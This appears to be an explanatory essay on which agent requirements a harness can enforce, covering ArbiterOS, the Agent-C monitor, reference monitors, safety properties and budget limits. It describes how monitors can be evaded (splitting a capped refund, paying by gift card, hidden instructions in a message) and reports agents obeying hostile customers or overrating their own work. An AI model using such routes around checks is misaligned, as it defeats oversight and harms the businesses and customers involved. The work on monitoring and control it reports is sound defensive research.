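# Which requirements for general intelligence can be supplied from outside an AI model, and which cannot

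## What it means to supply a requirement from outside the model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, and in ordinary use the weights no longer change. The network cannot by itself issue a payment, keep a record of yesterday's conversation, or stop once it has cost its owner five dollars. Software around the network does these things. It calls the network, passes it information, carries out actions specified in the network's output, and checks or blocks some of them. Engineers call all the code around the network a harness, or a scaffold. Here, "model" means the trained network alone, and "system" means the model and harness together.

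People who build on language models often divide the requirements for an intelligent and trustworthy machine between the model and its harness, the software around it. On this view, the harness can supply readable traces of what happened, hard rules on permitted steps, limits on money and time, and audit trails (lasting records that nobody can quietly alter). The model has to supply the reasoning, above all compositional reasoning (combining known steps to solve a new problem) and causal reasoning (working out what an intervention would change). Whether this division is right depends partly on what "supply" means.

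### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $45 kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The harness puts the message, the shop's refund policy and a list of available tools into one input and calls the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the query and calls the model again with the result added, and the model outputs a request to refund $45. Before the harness pays, a few lines of code compare the amount with the original price, confirm that the shop has not already refunded the order, and reject any payment above $100. The request passes, so the harness calls the payment service, logs the refund, and calls the model once more for a reply to the customer.

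In this exchange the model read a complaint in free text, classed a leak as a fault under the policy, and worded an answer. These are native capacities, which the model exercises without help from a harness. The $100 cap is an external constraint, which holds whatever the model outputs. If a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to pay out $5,000 and the model follows it, the code still rejects the request. The same limit written into the model's instructions ("never refund more than $100") works only when the model complies.

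Definitions of a harness differ in how much weight they give that last point. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; tools; management of the model's input; and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses a broader definition that spread among engineers early that year, in which an agent is a model plus a harness and the harness is everything except the model. AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes scaffolding as code around a model that adds to its capabilities, and says the term typically excludes changes to the network's internals, such as further training. Macedo's test would exclude a program that called a model in a loop and enforced nothing. The broad sense is more useful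 for asking which requirements can be supplied from outside the model, because a program that enforces nothing might still add reasoning.

### The case for a separate governor

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the division its strongest form in *From Craft to Constitution*. They propose ArbiterOS, a harness designed like an operating system. Its governor, a deterministic program (one that always gives the same result for the same input), intercepts each step of the model's work and checks it before the next one runs. They oppose what they call the "model-centric" view that a sufficiently advanced model could take over its own safety, reliability and verification logic, making an external governor unnecessary.

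Their reply separates two kinds of property. The quality of a model's reasoning is a property of the model, and even near-perfect accuracy amounts to a probability of being right. Other properties belong to the running system and have to hold regardless of how any single component behaves. So the argument grants the opponent almost everything about future capability and still goes through. It rests on three engineering examples:

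- An outside service returns the error "503 Service Unavailable", a connection times out, or data arrives corrupted. Better reasoning does not prevent such faults, and the system needs a fallback that always runs.
- A task has a budget of $5 or a time limit of 500 milliseconds. Asking the model to stay within it is no enforcement. A separate check has to stop or reroute the work.
- A bank or hospital must prove that a verification step took place. The proof has to be a tamper-proof record, which the model cannot produce on its own.

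Xu and colleagues draw from these the principle that the governor must be separate from the governed. In their comparison, a brilliant lawyer may draft a contract but should not also judge a dispute over it.

Requirements can be separated from the model to different degrees. In a research system called TrustAgent, the agent consults a written "constitution", so compliance still depends on the model's output. In OpenAI's AgentKit, developers place "guardrail" and approval steps in a workflow, and these checks protect only the places where developers put them. ArbiterOS is meant to intercept every transition. At the refund desk, the first approach is like a sentence in the instructions. The second is like a check in front of the refund tool, which might not cover a store-credit tool added later. The third is like a single gate through which all money leaves.

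The argument seems right for the three examples, because each rule needs only a fact that a program can read directly: an error code, a clock, a running total, or the completion of a step. But Xu and colleagues also describe checks in which a second model may grade an output, and a confidence below 0.8 then triggers a stricter check or a human review. That trigger is deterministic, but it depends on a grade that is not. Similarly, a log can prove that a verification step ran, but not that the step would have caught an error. A governor in a separate program doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but its judgements can still be wrong, and when they come from another model they carry the same uncertainty that the separate program was meant to remove. Xu and colleagues argue from engineering principle and examples, and give no measurements of how often self-governing models fail.

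### Three rival views

**Harnesses can add reasoning.** Many engineers build a harness to solve problems that the model alone does not. In a case published by Anthropic, a developer there asked its model Claude Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once in a harness where the model filled three roles: a planner, a builder, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program and filed bugs. The single agent produced a game that did not respond to input. The harness cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that the developer could play. Each setup was run only once, and the person who designed the harness judged the results, so the case illustrates the claim more than it supports it. The harness used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work when asked to grade it, and making that evaluator sceptical proved far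 easier than making the builder self-critical.

A theoretical version appears in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), which argues that a model that can carry out every step of a harness may still be unable to represent the computation those steps make up together, and proves this for one setting under standard assumptions. If so, the division view is mistaken about reasoning, because the program can do some of it.

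Some people at AI companies expect harnesses, or scaffolds, to be temporary. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space interview, Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, predicted that scaffolds would be "washed away by scale". He pointed to the elaborate programs engineers once built to get something like reasoning from GPT-4o by calling it many times. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, later did the same from a single question, and the old scaffolding often made them worse. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why the Model Eats the Harness*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google expects the current rush to build harnesses to last about 12 months.

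The model would absorb the harness's work through training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that training on coding-agent work replaces three jobs that a harness used to do: searching over what to try next, recovering from a failed step, and deciding when a result is good enough. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a direct route, in which a harness produces the training material for a model that then runs without it. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or system.

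Nearly everything in these accounts concerns performance. Brown's examples are reasoning scaffolds and the routers that choose between a fast model and a slow one, not spending caps or logs. So Brown could be right about one part of the harness and Xu and colleagues about another. Their views conflict only if someone extends the prediction to the rules themselves. A model that has learned to respect the $100 cap does so only with some probability.

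One job, handling faults, appears on both sides. Xu and colleagues assign it to the harness, while the training hypothesis moves it into the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that splits it between the two. When the environment running the model's code crashes, the harness catches the failure and reports it to the model as an error, and the model's output determines whether there is another attempt. Treating detection as automatic and the response as a judgement seems to describe fault handling better than either side does.

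Practitioners who have watched parts of a harness become outdated tend to predict that better models will make some parts unnecessary but not others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) finds that parts which compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary, while parts that separate roles or limit what each agent has to read do not obviously depend on the model's strength. A task longer than the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, will always need some harness. The Anthropic developer expected better models to change which harnesses are useful, but not to reduce their number.

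**Outer limits are not enough for a capable agent.** If a customer who is owed nothing demands $400 and the model decides to pay, it can get around the cap by sending four requests for $100, each of which passes a check that looks only at the amount. The shop can add a limit on the total per customer, but the model may already be issuing gift cards instead. Each patch closes only a route that somebody thought of. People who hold this view conclude that the more capable an agent is, the more depends on what it is disposed to do where no rule applies.

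A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, raised this worry, arguing that current work on aligning language models helps but is not enough to align agents built out of them. It remains open whether such an agent's goals are precise enough and "reflexively stable" (roughly, whether they would survive the agent's own reflection on them) once the system has full freedom. Engineers face a smaller version of this problem. *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that giving an agent a credential with few permissions assumes something about what the agent cannot do with it, and that this assumption weakens as Claude gets smarter. Anthropic still addressed this from outside the model, by putting the credentials where the model's code could not reach them.

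Xu and colleagues see reliance on the agent's own compliance as the weakness that a design should remove. They disagree with the third view mainly about how many of an agent's dangerous actions a set of rules can cover. Rules may cover nearly all of them at a refund desk, where money leaves through a single checkpoint, but surely far fewer when the agent has a general-purpose computer and an internet connection.

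### Whose list of requirements?

Researchers don't agree on what general intelligence requires. In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed defining intelligence by performance across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. In 2017, Lake and colleagues argued that a human-like learner must start with intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the ability to combine parts. In 2019, Chollet argued for measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

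Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, reviews these and asks a different question: what structural properties would any general intelligence need? Bakshi answers with a table of 23 "constraints" at several levels of description. Symbol grounding, the tie between a word and the thing it names, belongs to the interface between an agent and its surroundings, and causal reasoning belongs to the computational level. Embodiment, the transmission of culture, participation in institutions, and the ability to handle other agents' incentives belong to higher levels.

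Bakshi, an attorney in New Delhi, argues that these constraints are not reducible to one another. Progress on one is not progress on the rest, so no single architectural advance can produce general intelligence. The argument extends, by what Bakshi calls analogy, Jerry Fodor's 1974 case against reducing sciences such as economics to physics: the same higher-level property can take indefinitely many lower-level forms, so no lower-level law captures it. A candidate had to pass four criteria to enter the table:

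- necessity: any general intelligence needs it, and not only the human kind;
- independence: it does not follow from another entry;
- level specificity: no other entry captures it at its level of description;
- evidential support: at least two independent research traditions back it.

Bakshi reduced 30 candidate requirements to 23, mostly by merging them. He examines only six in full and calls the other 17 provisional. The list is one author's proposal, and its judgments about what AI systems lack extend only to early 2026.

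Compared with the division view, the table lacks rows for spending limits, rules on the order of steps and audit trails. The nearest entry, "systemic coherence", includes the capacity to build oversight that is itself subject to oversight. Compositional reasoning has no row of its own either, though Lake and colleagues count it as basic. The things a harness supplies most easily are mostly conditions for trusting a system with a task, which few people would call ingredients of intelligence. The division is neat partly because it mixes these conditions with requirements for intelligence.

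The wording of a requirement can also decide in advance whether anything outside the model can meet it. Bakshi accepts that AI products now routinely write notes and read them back in later sessions, but denies that this meets the requirement for a persistent model of the world, because the notes are stored outside the network. Bakshi requires the network to revise its own weights, so no harness could ever qualify. Yet the paper's working definition of general intelligence, a capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, is explicitly neutral about mechanism. Its discussion of institutions also relies on Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, in which the crew often works out the answer together, using instruments and procedures, rather than any single mind doing so. If the instruments count as part of the system that navigates, it is hard to see why a model's notes should not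 count as part of the system being assessed. Whether outside components can meet a requirement can be tested if the requirement is stated in terms of what the system can do.

### Guaranteed on every run, or done well enough

People in these disputes use "met" in two senses. One is a guarantee, meaning that the requirement holds on every run under stated assumptions. The other is performance, meaning how often and how well the system meets it. Suppose a model has written instructions to refuse refunds over $100, and it receives 10,000 such requests a year. If it refuses 99.9% of them, ten get through. If code does the check instead, none get through, provided that every payment passes through the check and the amount arrives in dollars.

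Small failure rates also compound. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports an argument by the researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a system with a 5% chance of error per step will usually fail a 15-step task. If the errors are independent, it succeeds about 46% of the time. This is a reason to want better performance, which a harness that catches errors along the way may provide without guaranteeing success.

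A guarantee can be narrow. The cap limits each payment but doesn't check whether the kettle leaked, so a system that pays $45 to every liar still satisfies it. The shop has no rule it can enforce for judging whether the kettle leaked, and can only ask for a high rate of correct answers. The guarantee can also conflict with good performance, as when the cap blocks a payment to a customer who is owed $140. Much of the disagreement over whether models will outgrow their harnesses eases once it is clear that Brown is talking about performance and Xu and colleagues are talking about guarantees.

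### Four questions for any case

Four questions help to place a particular system, experiment or law. The refund cap serves as the example.

1. *What does the outer part secure?* No single payment exceeds $100, on any run, as long as all payments pass through the check.
2. *What does it leave to the model?* Whether a refund is due at all, and what to tell the customer.
3. *What must the outer part already know?* One number, and where to find the amount in the request. A rule such as "refund only faulty goods" would need far more. The harness would have to find out whether the kettle is faulty, and for that it must rely on a technician, on the customer's word, or on a model.
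4. *What happens as models improve?*

The last of these questions has no single answer, even within one company's products. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up long tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they had the harness clear the window and start a fresh agent with a handover note. The next model they tried, Opus 4.5, did not finish early, and they called the resets "dead weight". Other jobs move from the harness to the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter the output of its own tools raised its accuracy on a web-browsing test from 45.3% to 61.6%. The need to keep credentials out of the model's reach, however, never depended on the model being weak, and it grows as models get stronger. The $100 cap will hold against any future model as it does now, but it will protect the shop less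 once a model can work out how to split a $400 payment into four payments of $100.

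## Hard rules on the order of actions: Agent-C

A check needs a record of past actions to catch a $400 refund split into four payments of $100. Many ordinary business rules depend on such a record. For example, "Identify the customer before paying a refund" allows a refund only after the agent has identified the customer, so a check must use the record of earlier actions to tell whether a refund breaks the rule.

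*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a part of a harness that enforces rules on the order of actions. Agent-C is a monitor, a program that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can block it. It compares every tool call (a model's request for an action, such as a database query or a payment) with the calls that came before.

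In one test conversation from the Agent-C paper, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent ran under DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model reads the shop's English-language policy and judges each tool call. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without establishing who was asking. The lookup itself was not unusual, and the judging model allowed it.

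### Writing the rule

With Agent-C, a developer writes the policy in a small formal language. Adapted to the refund desk and slightly simplified, the identification rule looks like this:

```
before( pay_refund(order), True,
        f: find_customer_by_email(email),
        output(f) != "not found" && state(owner(order)) == output(f) )
```

The first slot names the action the rule controls. The second limits when the rule applies, and `True` means always. The third names the action that must have come earlier. The last slot checks that the earlier search found somebody and that this person owns the order. Without the ownership test, a customer could identify herself correctly and then collect a refund on a stranger's order.

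Some rules need facts that never come up in the conversation. The word `state` marks a fact that Agent-C reads from the shop's database, through a read-only function supplied by the tool's developer. In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to her PayPal account, against the shop's policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions contained the policy. Under Agent-C, a rule compared the requested payment method with the one in the order record, and the agent refused and passed the case to a human. A similar rule could limit a customer's total refunds, using a function that returns the total to date.

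The language also has "after" rules, which require a later action, such as closing every file the agent opens. A "forall" rule restricts every use of a tool. An "exists" rule requires an action to take place at some point, and a "seq" rule requires two actions to take place in order.

Translating an English policy into a formula can lose part of the policy. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card" and doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool may well do so.

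### From a proposed call to a permitted one

Agent-C keeps an execution trace, the harness's record of each call, its inputs, its output, and the database facts read just before it. It turns both the trace and the rules into logical formulas. For the refund rule the formula is

∀t [ refund(t) → ∃t′ < t ( identify(t′) ∧ match(t′, t) ) ]

Under this rule, if the agent pays a refund at time t, it must have identified a customer at some earlier time t′, and the two calls must satisfy the tests in the last slot.

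When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the end of the trace and passes the formulas to Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Z3 checks whether the longer trace has any continuation that satisfies every rule. Agent-C blocks a refund with no identification before it, because later calls cannot change the past. It lets the agent open a file, because the agent may still close it. Agent-C allows a call only if Z3 confirms within its two-minute limit that a valid continuation exists.

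A refusal alone would leave the task unfinished, so Agent-C has the model generate a different call. How it does this depends on the access it has to the model:

- Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Agent-C can then read the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It generates the call in pieces, first the tool name and then each argument. If Z3 rejects the result, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool name and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected choice.
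- Companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not reveal all these probabilities. Agent-C then has to request the whole call again.

After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message listing possible reasons to the model's next input. In the refund desk example, this is meant to prompt the model to ask for the customer's email address. Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed more retail tasks when it generated calls in pieces than when it was asked for whole calls (42.1% against 36.5%), and it used far fewer tokens. It followed the rules 100% of the time with both methods.

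Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it will still comply after any call this procedure allows. The proof does not guarantee that the model will find a permitted call that also does what the customer needs.

### Rule-following and task success

The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 hostile cases to each set, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran three open-weight Qwen3 models and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, whose makers have since released stronger models. The table gives percentages for the ordinary tasks, first without Agent-C and then with it.

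| Model | Retail: followed the rules | Retail: completed the task | Airline: followed the rules | Airline: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5 → 100 | 11.3 → 42.1 | 34.7 → 100 | 12.0 → 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 → 100 | 17.5 → 52.8 | 30.7 → 100 | 14.7 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
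| GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

The scores of 100 are expected, since Agent-C by design blocks any call that breaks an encoded rule. The completion scores are more informative, because strict rules could easily have made the agents less useful but did not.

On retail tasks, enforcement raised the completion rate by 28 to 35 percentage points for the Qwen models and by less than 4 for the commercial ones. A task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the policy. Without enforcement, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 37.7% of retail tasks, so its completion rate could not have exceeded that. Part of the gain comes from runs that would otherwise have reached the right result by breaking a rule. The rest may come from the refusals, which alert a weak model to a step it has skipped. Kamath and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

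Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 hostile retail cases and carried out the harmful request in 5. The far weaker Qwen3-8B followed the policy in 9. Seventeen cases are too few to rank models, but they suggest that good behaviour with ordinary customers is a poor guide to behaviour with dishonest ones. With Agent-C, no model completed a harmful request.

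Enforcement also took time. With Qwen3-32B, the average ordinary task went from 333 seconds to 480.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes AgentSpec, an earlier system with simpler rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, run a preset action, or have a language model re-examine the plan. In the paper's tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions.

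Kamath and colleagues ran AgentSpec on the same customer-service tasks. With Qwen3-32B, it raised rule-following on retail tasks to 84.1% and completion to 37.4%. On airline tasks it completed slightly more than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%, but followed the rules in only 79.3%. Since Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, the comparison may favour their own. DynaGuard, which uses a judging model, brought retail rule-following to 77.1% but cut completion from 25.5% with no guardrail to 9.6%.

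### The refund rule as an automaton

A three-state automaton can express the refund rule, so the rule does not need a theorem prover. An automaton is a machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them depending on what happens.

```
                 customer identified
 UNIDENTIFIED  ----------------------->  IDENTIFIED
      |                                  (refunds allowed)
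      |
      |  refund
      v
  VIOLATION
```

Any event without an arrow leaves the state as it was. Here are a permitted and a forbidden sequence:

| Step | Permitted sequence | State | Forbidden sequence | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up returns policy | Unidentified | Look up returns policy | Unidentified |
| 2 | Search for customer, none found | Unidentified | Refund $45 | Violation |
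| 3 | Search again, customer found | Identified | | |
| 4 | Refund $45 | Identified | | |

A monitor runs the automaton one step ahead of the system. In the forbidden sequence, it computes that the refund would lead to Violation, so it blocks the refund. No money has moved, so the actual state is still Unidentified, and a system like Agent-C can let the model try a different action.

The diagram covers one customer. If an agent serves several people in one session, the monitor needs a copy of the automaton for each person. Otherwise, identifying Alice would allow a refund for Bob. The ownership test in the Agent-C rule also prevents this error.

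No arrow leads out of the Violation state, so once an agent has paid an unidentified customer, nothing it does later makes the sequence acceptable. A monitor can enforce only rules of this kind, where later actions cannot repair a violation.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The basic design is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered US Air Force computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. The study proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

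- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every attempt, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, which violated the second condition. The operating system itself did not meet the third condition for a monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

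The three-state automaton meets the third condition easily. Agent-C meets it less easily, because its verdicts depend on Z3, a large program, and on the functions that tool developers write to read the database. Anderson also found that computers of 1972 could be made reasonably safe if users could only send queries to a database, but not if they could write their own programs. A refund desk differs from an agent with a general-purpose computer in the same way.

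*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system and stop it. The argument has three steps. First, the monitor sees one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Second, the monitor must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step might put things right, because it cannot know whether that step will come. Third, the monitor must reach any rejection after a finite number of steps.

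Rules that meet all three demands are safety properties, a term from formal verification that has little to do with harm. A rule is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has some step i such that every possible run starting with the first i steps of σ also breaks it. "No refund before identification" is a safety property, where i is the step at which the refund is paid to a customer who hasn't been identified.

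The first step already excludes some rules that a shop might care about. Suppose the shop wants refund decisions not to depend on a customer's nationality. You cannot tell from one conversation whether the agent complied, because compliance depends on what it would have decided if a customer of another nationality had made the same complaint. Schneider makes this point about information leaks, which also depend on how a run compares with runs that did not take place.

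Agent-C has the model propose another action instead of just stopping the system. According to Schneider, a monitor that can either notify the system or stop it can enforce exactly the same rules as one that can only stop it. So these second attempts help Agent-C's agents finish their tasks, but they don't allow Agent-C to enforce new kinds of rules.

### "The customer is eventually answered"

Suppose the shop wants every customer to get an answer eventually. However many steps pass in silence, an answer may still come, so the agent never definitely breaks the rule and the monitor never has grounds to act. Requirements that something good eventually happens are called liveness properties. Stopping the agent can prevent a forbidden refund, but it can't enforce a liveness property, because a stopped agent answers nobody.

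In Schneider's commercial example, an automaton can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting.

Adding a deadline can turn a rule into a safety property. "Answer within 20 steps" is a safety property because a run breaks it at a definite point, the twentieth step without an answer. A monitor can enforce it by blocking everything but an answer at that step, or by stopping the agent just before. Stopping the agent keeps it from breaking the rule but leaves the customer without an answer. To ensure an answer, the harness must be able to act itself, for instance by sending a standard message or passing the case to an employee. A harness that can do this can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties, but it cannot ensure that the answer is good.

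Deadlines in minutes are harder to enforce than deadlines in steps. "Answer within ten minutes" is also a safety property, but Schneider shows that a monitor that can only stop the system cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. A harness with its own timer could send the standard message after nine minutes, if the message service is working.

Agent-C has the same limit with its "after" rules, which require an agent to do something later. It can detect a violation but cannot prevent one. If an agent opens a file and then tries to finish without closing it, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error. The theorem about whole runs covers only runs that end properly.

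A different design puts the order of steps into the program from the start. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that developers should not leave loops, branches and sequences to a model. In their example, eight web pages must be fetched and summarised. A model in charge may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, while a three-line loop visits all eight. Telling the model to follow rules works less well as the number of rules grows, and with more than twenty in one set of instructions, some drop out of the model's attention after a few steps. Like Xu and colleagues, they hold that a stronger model would reduce such errors without ruling them out.

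At the refund desk, such a program would ask for the email address, search for the customer, call the model to judge the complaint, pay or decline, and send a reply. The reply is a line in the program, so the customer gets one if every earlier step finishes or times out. A monitor can't guarantee this. But someone must know the right order in advance, and Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research, for example, may go better with the model in charge. They report that their computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks in a standard test within 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model completed 72.1% within 100 steps. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, so control of the steps may not account for the whole gap.

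### Unseen actions and vague words

A monitor has to detect every action its rule covers. Schneider's example is the rule "send no messages after reading a file", which works only if the developer has found every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. At the refund desk, an automaton that counts only uses of the refund tool misses refunds given as store credit or gift cards.

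Agent-C assumes that no other program changes the shop's database while it works. If two agents handle the same order at the same time, each may find that nobody has paid the refund, and both may then pay it.

One remedy is to reverse the default, so that nothing happens without approval. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, warns that a check wrapped around an agent can leave some paths unchecked, and proposes a design that cannot carry out a decision until any required human review is complete. In a small test of 11 medical insurance appeals, two ordinary agents each carried out five or six wrong decisions without human review, while this design carried out none.

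The other difficulty is that the automaton has an arrow for "customer identified", but something else has to determine whether that has happened. In the benchmark, an email address is enough to identify a customer, so anyone who knows Sofia Li's address can pass as her. Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor assumes the system has already established who each user is.

Some of the benchmark's rules also require the customer's explicit consent before a change. For these, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval in the trace. Agent-C can then guarantee that this call comes before the change. But the agent makes the call, and nothing in the rule prevents it from doing so when the customer has not agreed, so the truth of the record still depends on the model.

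There may be no adequate test for words such as "harmful". AgentSpec's conditions include whether a command is destructive and whether an object is fragile. A program can check for `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, but it will not detect every script that overwrites the same files with zeros. If a language model decides instead, the rule again depends on a model's judgement.

Models can also help to write the rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, Qwen3-8B scored exactly the same as with the handwritten version, though that policy was already quite precise. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules to keep robot agents from dangerous actions. About 96% of what the rules flagged was dangerous, but they missed 29% of the dangers, which a monitor would let through even if it enforced the rules perfectly.

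### When a strict format leaves no room to reason

With open-weight models, Agent-C relies on constrained generation. At each step, a program rules out every token that would break a given grammar, and the model chooses among the rest. The output therefore has a valid form, such as a tool call that the harness can read. Earlier experiments had found that strict formats sometimes made answers less accurate. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the Agent-C paper, explains why and proposes a remedy.

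If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model produces a single token after one pass through its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the number of successive steps it can carry out does not grow with the problem. But finding out whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets may take more successive steps on larger maps. Banerjee and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no model of this type can answer every such question in one pass. A suitable model can if it is allowed to write out intermediate steps first. The remedy is therefore a grammar that allows a stretch of reasoning before an answer in the strict format.

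CRANE is a practical version of this. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, `<<`. The program then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, `>>`, and the model is free again. On maths word problems with symbols in place of numbers, nine models scored as follows in three of the cases (percentage correct):

| Model | Strict format throughout | Free text with reasoning | CRANE |
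|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Across all nine models, the strict format scored 0 to 8 points lower than free reasoning, and CRANE scored higher than both every time. The strict format did about as well as free text without a prompt to reason, which suggests that the lower scores come from the missing reasoning rather than the grammar itself. A second test supports this explanation. Models translated arguments into formal logic using a grammar that permits comments, which gave them room to reason inside the format. The strict format then beat free text for all three models tested, by 7 to 9 points for two and by half a point for the third.

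These were small models from 2024 and early 2025, and the proof covers only grammars with a finite list of possible answers, so it doesn't apply to the grammar for the maths problems. The advice to leave room for reasoning before a strict answer still seems sound, and following it adds little overhead to the harness.

CRANE weakens the guarantee of valid output. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 99% of the answers were valid expressions under the strict format and 94% under CRANE. CRANE applies the grammar only after the model writes the opening marker, and the model may not write it.

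## Limits on resources and reach: OpenAI's containment measures of 2026

An agent can take its steps in the right order and still run up a large bill or access a computer it shouldn't. Limits on resources cap the tokens, money, time, or tool calls the agent may use. Limits on reach restrict which machines and networks its actions can affect.

To limit how much an agent uses, the harness adds up its usage and stops calling the model when the total reaches the cap. A limit on reach, such as barring the agent from the internet, has no total to track. It holds only if every route from the agent's machine to the internet is closed, including any the security team hasn't thought of. Both limits are safety properties, so a monitor can in principle enforce either.

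### Checking before an expense or after it

A meter that checks spending after each expense can let an agent exceed its budget. Suppose an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5 budget, and its next call to the model will cost 30 cents. The meter lets the call through, records $5.20 and then stops the agent. The overrun is small because only one call was under way. If 50 agents share the budget and all start such a call while the meter reads $4.90, the bill comes to $19.90.

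A meter that checks before each expense needs an upper bound on the cost of the call. The harness can calculate one by counting the input tokens and setting a maximum output length. It reserves that amount, refuses the call if the reservation would exceed the budget, and releases whatever the call did not use. The total then never passes $5. This wastes some of the budget, because the harness will refuse a call that might have cost 30 cents but would have cost only eight.

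Counting calls requires no estimate, since each call counts as one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited the number of calls agents could make, partly because setting an accurate token budget in advance is often impractical for a task with many steps. They wanted to know what agents do with a larger allowance.

### A bigger allowance, mostly unspent

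The agents answered questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each tool had its own call limit, and a run ended when the agent gave an answer or reached either limit. In some runs, the agent saw how many calls it had used and how many remained, updated after every call. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer.

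| Limit per tool | Display | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | no | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Without the display, raising the limit from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed what the agents did. With a limit of 100, they made about 14 searches and left the other 86 calls unused because they had settled on an answer or were stuck. Agents with the display and a limit of 10 did as well as agents without it and a limit of 100, at about two thirds of the cost. Compared with agents that had the same limit but no display, they made only slightly more searches but opened nearly twice as many pages, which may explain the improvement.

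At a limit of 100, the display raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. This gain is close to the variation between runs, but the display helped in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The display also came with advice on using the tools at different levels of remaining budget, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the information from that of the advice.

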